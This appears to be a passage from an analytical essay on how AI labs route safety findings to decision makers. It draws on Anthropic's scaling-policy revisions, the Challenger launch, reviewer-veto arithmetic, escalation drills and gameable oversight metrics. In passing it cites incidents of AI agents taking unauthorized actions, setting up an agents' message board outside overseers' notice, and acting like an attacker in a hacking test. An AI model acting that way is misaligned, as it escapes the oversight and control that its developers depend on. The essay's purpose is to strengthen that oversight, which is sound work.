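A numerical limit would not have helped in April 2025, because nobody had thought to set one for sycophancy, but a rule about disagreement might have. The imaginary lab could decide that if an experienced tester objects, the launch waits up to three days while somebody finds out what she is reacting to. This would cause some pointless delays, but it would also work for faults that aren't on any list.

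### Limits that move

A company has the strongest reason to change a limit when obeying it becomes expensive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the best-documented case. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic matched levels of dangerous capability with sets of safeguards and committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

The policy had real effects at first. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model posed little biological risk, so it activated the third level of safeguards, which included classifiers to block dangerous answers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without such a policy. But eight days before activating the safeguards, Anthropic had narrowed the matching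 security standard, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders.

The next change to the policy was much larger. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it published a new version of the policy, which, according to GovAI, replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the commitment to pause.

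Anthropic gave several reasons. It had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory study also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Governments had acted slowly, and one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for the higher levels. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

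Karnofsky said that if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own policy would require it to slow down or stop, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. His account suggests that when a result above a strict limit automatically stops the company, the pressure that the decision maker would otherwise have felt can fall on the people who interpret the result, and distort findings at that earlier stage.

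Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. GovAI disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. It noted that the old policy already had an escape clause, which Anthropic had broadened in the second version, and argued that a company is better off being honest than leaving a promise in place that it won't follow. That is a reasonable defence of rewriting the policy, but it doesn't remove the worry that Anthropic relaxed the limit as it came close to reaching it.

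Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to delaying a highly capable model for safety reasons if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In other circumstances, the company says it would strongly consider a pause. The board must approve any change to the policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the change by the day it takes effect, so a limit could still change on the day it would have applied.

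Yet Anthropic has held back several models since it dropped the commitment. In April 2026 it decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, which *The Deferral Trap* calls an unusual step. The policy had no threshold for cyber capabilities at the time. That June the company released a model of similar ability, Claude Fable 5, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. After incidents reported in July, Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved product and research staff to security and safeguards work, and that each team had to meet criteria before returning to its usual work.

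On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company's shares rose about 7 per cent that morning. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models because it had found that its misuse classifiers were, in Amodei's words, "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

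Findings can evidently change decisions at a company that has made no binding promise to stop. This arrangement is weak because it depends on the leaders continuing to want it. Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic wrote down its standard for classifiers before testing them or worked it out after seeing the results.

A lab needs to be able to correct a badly designed limit. But the imaginary lab could rule that a new limit never applies to a model already in testing. It could also report each result against both the old and new limits for a year. The launch manager could still argue for a looser limit, but wouldn't benefit from it in March.

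### Who has to prove what

Even when a lab sets a numerical limit, the decision can depend on who has to prove which side of it the model is on. The red-teamer's fifty attempts could not settle whether the model was over or under the lab's imaginary limit of 10 per cent. The launch therefore goes ahead if she has to show that the model is over the limit, and waits if the launch manager has to show that it is under.

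The most famous dispute of this kind took place on the evening of 27 January 1986, when NASA was preparing to launch the space shuttle Challenger in unusually cold weather. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. In a teleconference with NASA, they recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA's booster managers attacked the reasoning. Thiokol asked for a break, during which a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After about half an hour, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and recommended launching. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

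The engineer Roger Boisjoly later testified that his side had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe, the reverse of a normal flight review. Robert Lund, the head of engineering, similarly said that he and his colleagues had looked for a way to prove the booster would not work and couldn't find one.

The engineers had more evidence than they realized. They mostly discussed the flights on which O-rings were damaged, and these included a warm one, so the link with temperature looked weak. Nobody that evening compared these with the undamaged flights, as investigators later did. All four launches below 65°F had caused damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest is about one in 300. If Thiokol had instead had to prove that the seals would work, the engineers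 wouldn't have needed this comparison to make their case, because the shuttle had never flown in such cold.

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, called the launch decision flawed. It found that the officials who made the final decision had not known about Thiokol's initial recommendation not to launch or its engineers' continuing opposition, and thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. The engineers' warning had been overruled at a lower level and was not passed up. The commission also found that NASA had played down the problem with the booster joints in briefings as it got worse, and had finally accepted it as a risk of flying.

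Diane Vaughan, whose study of the accident produced the idea of structural secrecy, read the same events differently. NASA had formally restricted launches because of the O-rings in July 1985 and then waived the restriction before every flight. This looked reckless to the commission, and Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking rules. But in a passage that Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reproduces, she describes discovering that such actions were "completely in accordance with NASA rules". Each time the O-rings came back damaged and the shuttle came back safely, engineers and managers analysed the damage and convinced themselves it was acceptable. She called this the normalization of deviance. In her view, the managers on the teleconference were demanding solid data as they always did, and Thiokol's argument fell short of the usual standard.

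If the commission is right, a fuller report to the top officials might have saved the crew. But conscientious people following the rules could make the same decision again if Vaughan is right, and NASA needed a different rule for cases with poor data. A lab would be wise to prepare for both incomplete reports and rules that handle poor data badly.

Written limits do not by themselves settle who has the burden of proof, even in the nuclear industry. In late 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspected that parts of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio were cracked. They drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of the year, but the commission let the plant run until February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. The commission's inspector general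 concluded that the commission had informally come to demand absolute proof of a problem, although the operator was supposed to give reasonable assurance of safety.

The right burden of proof depends on which mistake is worse. If releasing an unsafe model is 20 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the company should delay whenever it puts the chance that the model is unsafe above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. A company that waits for proof of danger acts as if delaying a safe model were the worse mistake.

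A good objection to asking for proof of safety is that nobody can supply it. Karnofsky expects Anthropic to spend a long time unable to show either that the risk is low or that it is high. A rule that stopped every launch in that situation might stop all of them, and managers would soon find ways around it. Asking for proof of something narrower helps. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a filter lets through fewer than 1 per cent of the red-teamer's prompts, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a success. An automated test can do this in a day. The result does not prove that the model is safe, but it is reasonable to expect a launch manager to produce it.

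### Two reviewers and a veto

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, compares ways of combining fallible judgements, such as requiring two people to both approve a project or letting either approve it alone. Their reasoning also applies to releases. Suppose each of two reviewers, working independently, wrongly passes 20 per cent of unsafe releases and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of safe ones. The last two columns assume that 10 of every 100 proposed releases are unsafe.

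| Rule | Unsafe releases passed | Safe releases blocked | Unsafe passed, per 100 proposed | Safe blocked, per 100 proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% | 2 | 9 |
| Either of two can block | 4% | 19% | 0.4 | 17.1 |
| Both must agree to block | 36% | 1% | 3.6 | 0.9 |

If either reviewer can block a release, an unsafe one passes only when both miss the problem, a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2), and a safe one passes only when both approve it, an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9). If both must agree to block, the launch manager needs to persuade only one of them to let the release through.

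No single approval rule is best for every release. Compared with using one reviewer, giving two reviewers a veto each stops 1.6 more unsafe releases per 100 and blocks 8.1 more safe ones. That is worthwhile if an unsafe release is more than about five times as bad as a blocked safe one. If only one release in 100 were unsafe, an unsafe release would have to be about 56 times as bad. A lab could therefore give several people a veto over a model that may help with pathogens, and let one manager decide on a new tone of voice. Somebody would still have to notice when a change of tone also affects safety, as it did in the GPT-4o update.

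Real reviewers are not independent. If the second reviewer copies the first's verdict in half of all cases, two reviewers with vetoes let through 12 per cent of unsafe releases, instead of the 4 per cent they would let through if they judged independently. Copying is likely if both read the same summary, or if the second sees the first's verdict before forming her own.

A launch manager can also resubmit an unsafe release until it passes. If each review has a 4 per cent chance of passing it and reviewers judge it afresh each time, the chance that it passes at least once in five submissions is about 18 per cent. The lab should accept a resubmission only if something has changed, such as the model, the safeguards or the evidence.

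A veto also has little effect if its holder is afraid to use it. Thiokol, the contractor, had something close to a veto over the Challenger launch, because a senior NASA manager said during the teleconference that he would not launch against its recommendation. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position to accommodate a major customer. A safety officer whose bonus and job depend on the chief executive could easily yield to similar pressure.

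### Leaders who would rather not know

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that power and incentives determine what happens to a finding, and that the design of channels and committees matters little. On this view, leaders who want to launch will write weak limits, appoint agreeable reviewers and find reasons to make exceptions.

In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the emphasis on culture in Vaughan's account of Challenger drew attention away from power. NASA's managers were under pressure to launch, and they had the power to get their way.

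Better information might not help. Martha Feldman and James March observed in *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981) that organizations collect a lot of information they never use, ask for more while ignoring what they have, and gather some of it only after they have decided. They argued that this is partly because gathering information makes a decision look rational and the people who made it look competent. The imaginary lab might order another 450 attempts mainly so it can later describe its testing as extensive.

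Some leaders may also prefer not to know what a safety finding shows. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Linh Vu and colleagues combined experiments with more than 6,000 participants. About 40 per cent of people declined to learn how their decision would affect somebody else, even though they could easily find out, and people behaved less generously when they could remain ignorant. The experiments involved small sums and anonymous strangers. An executive has a further reason to avoid knowing, because a written warning can become evidence in court.

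The objection is largely correct about a leader who is determined to launch and whom nobody can remove, because no form would stop that person. But most leaders are less determined and care what directors, colleagues, regulators and courts will think, and structure can change what those groups can see.

The lab could start by requiring written reasons from anyone who overrules a serious finding. It is more awkward to sign a statement that "the launch date is fixed" than to say it in a meeting. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more carefully when they know, before deciding, that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. People who have already committed to a decision tend to look for better arguments for it. The decision maker should therefore know from the start that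 the board's safety committee will read her reasons.

Some evidence from inside a lab suggests that keeping a record for others to read affects decisions. In 2025 Anthropic published a report on the safeguards it had activated that May. Karnofsky writes that when staff later considered exempting a customer from the classifiers or changing how they worked, somebody often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. He helped write the report, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the effect he describes is believable. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* applies the same idea to safety goals by preserving the original wording and target date of each goal that the company has completed or significantly changed. A lab could keep a similar list of overruled findings for its directors and outside evaluators, even if much of it had to stay secret.

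Records can also make people more guarded. In 2008 General Motors trained employees to avoid 69 words and phrases in their reports, including "defect" and "safety". If a lab punished people for what they wrote down, its records would soon understate the problems its staff had found.

The British government combines written reasons, a record and named responsibility in one procedure. The most senior official in each department is personally answerable to Parliament for its spending. An official who thinks a minister's plan is improper or poor value can ask for a written direction before carrying it out. The National Audit Office receives the exchange, and the government normally publishes it. In June 2015 the senior official at the Cabinet Office objected to a £3 million grant to a charity called Kids Company. Two ministers directed him to pay it, and the charity closed in August, days after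 getting the money. The procedure did not prevent a bad decision, but it made clear who had made it, which General Motors' investigators could not establish for the ignition switch.

The equivalent for the three working answers would be a signed statement from the decision maker that she has read the specialist's objection, accepts the remaining risk and has given her reasons. A determined company can still find someone willing to sign. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so a vice-president in Utah signed it. But because he had refused, McDonald was able to tell the investigators plainly that there had been a dispute.

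The red-teamer can use the same approach before she begins another 450 attempts, by asking the decision maker to write down which result would delay the launch. If no result would, the board should be told, and she can skip the attempts.

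## How can a lab test whether its channels work?

Even a sincere promise to delay a launch if a certain result comes in is useless if nobody tells the decision maker the result. Before any accident happens, a lab can test whether somebody would tell her. The head of internal audit is the natural person to run the tests. At a lab without one, a safety lead with no stake in the launch date could run them, provided the board lets her read whatever she needs.

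### Tracing old findings

The easiest check uses findings the lab already has. The auditor takes the document that a decision maker read before a launch and traces each safety claim in it back through slides, drafts and messages to the original transcripts. This shows how the wording changed, but not which findings never reached the document. To find those, she also picks test logs, register entries and messages at random, adds every finding that anyone rated as serious, and traces each one forward until it reaches a decision maker or goes no further.

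Suppose she traces the imaginary lab's three working answers and turns up these documents.

| Date | Document | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Red-teamer's notes | "Three of 50 gave what looks like working help" | Nothing yet |
| 6 March | Register | "Two of the three answers would work" | The specialist added her judgement |
| 17 March | Safeguards summary | "The filter cuts the success rate to 0.4%" | The range, which runs up to 1.6%, is missing |
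| 20 March | Decision memo | "The filter works and the remaining risk is low" | The rate is missing, and so is the dispute about textbooks |

The finding took 18 days to reach the decision maker. She received a fair account of the filter but did not learn that the true rate could be nearly four times the estimate, or that her staff disagreed about whether to count help that is also available in a textbook.

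Two people should separately judge whether a new wording changes the meaning, since this is partly a matter of opinion. They should not know how each case ended, and the auditor should mix in findings that came to nothing.

A forward trace needs both the date a problem began and the date someone at the lab noticed it. OpenAI dates the first post on its agents' message board to 12 May 2026, about two weeks before an internal team noticed the board. Those two weeks measure how well the company detected the problem, and the weeks that followed measure how well it passed the finding on. A lab that combined the two periods might improve its monitoring when it needed a better escalation rule.

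### Planting a finding

In a drill, the auditor plants a realistic finding and watches what happens to it. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) reports on 95 unannounced drills at 49 New York hospitals. In each drill, an actor walked into the emergency department with a story that suggested either measles or MERS, a dangerous respiratory disease. At most two employees at each hospital knew about the visit. Staff passed if they masked and isolated the actor.

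Hospitals passed 78 per cent of the drills. They passed 88 per cent when staff asked about recent travel and 21 per cent when staff did not. Staff who ask about travel may be more careful in general, so the question may not explain the whole difference. But the result gives a hospital a reason to check whether its staff ask. A lab might similarly find that alerts get further when the responder has to search for earlier sightings.

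The drills were less useful for ranking hospitals, because each hospital had only about two. Of the 49 hospitals, 39 per cent failed at least once, which is about the share expected if every hospital had the same 22 per cent chance of failing each drill (1 − 0.78² ≈ 0.39). Two drills per team would also be too few for a lab to rank its teams.

American nuclear plants practise something closer to escalation. Operators have 15 minutes to declare an emergency once the signs are available, and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tracks how often they do such tasks accurately and on time, and a plant that falls below 90 per cent over two years can expect closer oversight. Each plant must decide in advance which drills will count, so it cannot leave out a drill that went badly. However, staff often know when an exercise will take place, so a high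 score mainly shows how well a prepared crew performs.

At the imaginary lab, the auditor could give a planted transcript to a red-teamer who knows about the drill, ask a contractor to report one, or add one to a reviewer's alerts. If transcripts planted with the head of evaluations reach the decision maker and those planted with contractors do not, findings are being held up or lost below the head of evaluations. The auditor should also plant some harmless findings, because managers who forward everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

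Whoever runs a drill must write down beforehand who has to receive the test finding, by when, and which facts and doubts it must include when it reaches them. Two senior people should know about the drill so that they can stop anyone from cancelling a real launch or calling a regulator because of it. Staff should know that the lab runs drills, but not when, and should treat every finding as real. If the lab punishes people who fail, their colleagues will start warning one another about drills.

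The auditor can also wait to tell the decision maker that the finding is a test until she has said what she would do about it. Doing this in the week before a launch would test whether the finding reaches her and whether she is willing to act on it.

### The drills OpenAI planned

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) similarly recommended safety drills at least once a year, partly to prepare the company to withstand pressure from its own business and culture. In April 2025 OpenAI decided to "deprioritize safety drills" and concentrate on continuously red-teaming its safeguards, which it considered a more durable approach.

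That is a sensible way to test a filter, but it does not test the people who receive a warning. In June 2026 the monitoring tool worked, but the on-call staff advised letting the run continue. Since the breach, OpenAI has been adding automated probes to check that its technical controls work. Its public description of incident response, in the May 2026 governance framework, covers detection, investigation and possible reviews afterwards, but doesn't mention drills.

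The 2025 framework contains a promising idea in an appendix. OpenAI suggests that one possible way to assess human oversight is through studies showing that people with the right expertise "reliably understand and act on monitor flags" before significant harm occurs. Such a study would test the first step in escalation.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed AI companies on whether they had run a full live emergency drill in the previous 12 months. But such a drill might start with an emergency that has already been declared, and so skip the step at which OpenAI's warnings stopped. No leading lab appears to have published results from a drill that follows a finding from a tester to a decision maker. The Frontier Model Forum believes that companies with tested escalation procedures respond better to incidents, but gives no data.

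### What 20 successful drills can prove

If a lab plants 20 serious findings and all of them reach decision makers, it can rule out only loss rates above about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A channel that loses 14 per cent of findings would still deliver all 20 about 5 per cent of the time (0.86²⁰). For *n* planted findings with none lost, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 divided by *n* when *n* is large.

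| Number of drills | Highest plausible miss rate if every finding arrives | Highest plausible miss rate if one is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

Twenty drills are much more likely to expose a bad channel. If the channel loses 30 per cent of findings, the chance that all 20 test findings arrive is less than one in 1,000.

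These figures assume that the drills are independent and resemble real findings. If the same attentive engineer handles all 20, the lab learns little about how her colleagues would respond. Planted findings also tend to be clearer than real ones, so some should be as ambiguous as a report that an agent behaved like an attacker during a hacking test.

A lab can frequently run drills that take little effort. Airport X-ray machines insert images of weapons into scans of real bags and alert the screener immediately if she misses one. A lab could similarly mix 300 transcripts from old incidents into its reviewers' alerts within a year, though this would test only whether reviewers recognize a serious finding, not what happens to it afterwards.

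### Asking decision makers and staff

Just before a launch, the auditor can ask the decision maker to write down the most serious findings she knows of, how likely she thinks the harm is, and who disagrees. The testers answer the same questions separately. In the imaginary case, the decision maker might guess that someone who asks the model twelve times has a 1 per cent chance of getting a working answer, while the testers' latest results imply about 5 per cent.

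The auditor should first ask the decision maker whether she has seen a finding, and then how serious she thinks it is. Her answers will help the auditor tell whether the finding was lost, changed on the way or overruled. Everyone has to answer before the launch, because people's memories of what they believed will change once they know how it went.

A staff survey can find problems that nobody has reported. Questions about a specific situation are more useful than a general question such as "Do you feel able to speak up?", which invites a polite yes. For example, the survey could describe an AI agent using a channel that nobody gave it and ask whom the employee would tell that day. The auditor can then check whether the person named could do anything about it. The survey should also ask what the employee did the last time they saw a serious problem.

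People can act very differently from how they expect to act. In a 2012 study by Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange, an experimenter asked students to help recruit others for an obviously unethical experiment. About 9 per cent reported him to an ethics committee. When the researchers described the situation to other students, about 65 per cent predicted that they would report him.

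Employees who are afraid may also ignore the survey. Suppose 120 of 200 employees reply and 90 per cent of them say they would report a problem. If only half of the other 80 would, the figure for all 200 is 74 per cent. An outside firm should collect the answers and withhold results for very small teams, so that nobody can work out who said what.

### Five measures and how to cheat on them

The board could follow five numbers from these checks. Staff or managers could make any of them look better without improving the channel.

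| Measure | Definition | How to game it | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to authority | Median time from when a person first notices a serious problem until someone who can stop the run or launch acknowledges it | Log the finding late, or copy the executive in on everything | Take the starting time from messages and logs, and ask the executive what the finding was |
| Drill delivery | Share of serious planted findings that reach the right person by the deadline, with the main facts and doubts | Choose easy findings or warn staff | Let the auditor choose the findings and the dates |
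| Written outcomes | Share of serious findings that have, within 30 days, a written outcome, a named decider and reasons | Rate findings as less serious, or paste in standard reasons | Have a specialist rate a random sample again |
| Surviving doubts | Share of traced findings whose final summary keeps the original uncertainty and disagreement | Add the same vague caution to every summary | Ask the decision maker what the doubt was |
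| Known route | Share of all staff surveyed who name someone able to act and say they would tell that person | Coach staff beforehand, or survey only loyal teams | Change the situations each time and count people who do not reply separately |

The time to authority needs particular care because some findings never arrive and so have no time to record. In the hospital drills, Foote and colleagues give a median of 8.5 minutes from entry to isolation, but this covers only the 76 drills in which staff isolated the actor. Counting the other 19 as slower than all of these would raise the median. If a lab left out its lost findings, its median could improve because more of the slow findings were lost.

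The board should look at the five numbers together, because a lab that sends every finding straight to the chief executive would have a very short time to authority but probably few written outcomes. Managers' bonuses should not depend on any of the numbers.

### Why the evidence from past cases is limited

Most of what researchers know about lost warnings comes from inquiries into disasters. These inquiries seldom check how often employees gave similar warnings before launches that went well, so it is hard to tell how well such warnings predict failure.

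In the 1980s Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts observed flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where even the most junior sailor on deck could halt operations if something looked unsafe. This is encouraging for labs that want to let junior staff stop a run. But the researchers chose organizations with good safety records and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed, so it is hard to tell which habits mattered.

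Knowing the outcome also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had read how a historical episode ended considered that ending more likely than people who had not. Those who had read the ending were largely unaware that it had influenced their judgment.

The labs publish too little to correct for this. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a blog post on the Hugging Face breach, criticizes OpenAI's report for including essentially none of its employees' reasoning.

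The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest thing to a comparison between labs. Seven experts graded nine companies, and for governance and accountability they gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. They relied on public material and a voluntary survey that five companies answered, so the grades mostly reflect what companies have written down or reported about themselves. OpenAI came first for risk assessment, but the experts could hardly have taken into account its team's sighting of the message board. The team saw it about a week before the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI's own security leaders did not know about the sighting.

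No controlled comparison of different structures at AI labs appears to exist. To make one possible, labs would need to share when each serious finding changed hands, the roles of the people involved, how severe the finding seemed at the time, and the outcome. They would also need to include findings that came to nothing and launches that went well, and record how their safety staff were organized at each date. Most of this reveals little about a model, so an outside body could collect it without seeing the dangerous details.

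Six large developers already share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, under a March 2025 agreement. According to the Forum, the information must be about weaknesses in models, threats to models or dangerous capabilities, so the members would probably have to widen the agreement to cover how findings are passed on inside a company.

Shared records could not easily separate the effect of a lab's structure from that of its leaders, because labs that choose a better structure may also have more careful leaders. A lab could separate the two with an experiment. It might give a second route to the decision maker to a randomly chosen half of its model teams, run the same drills in all of the teams, and extend the route to the rest six months later.

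The experiment would need about 120 drills of each structure to have an 80 per cent chance of telling one that loses 30 per cent of findings from one that loses 15 per cent. A single lab running 20 drills a year would take 12 years, while 12 labs running at that rate could finish in a year. The number needed would probably be higher, because drills at the same lab involve many of the same people.
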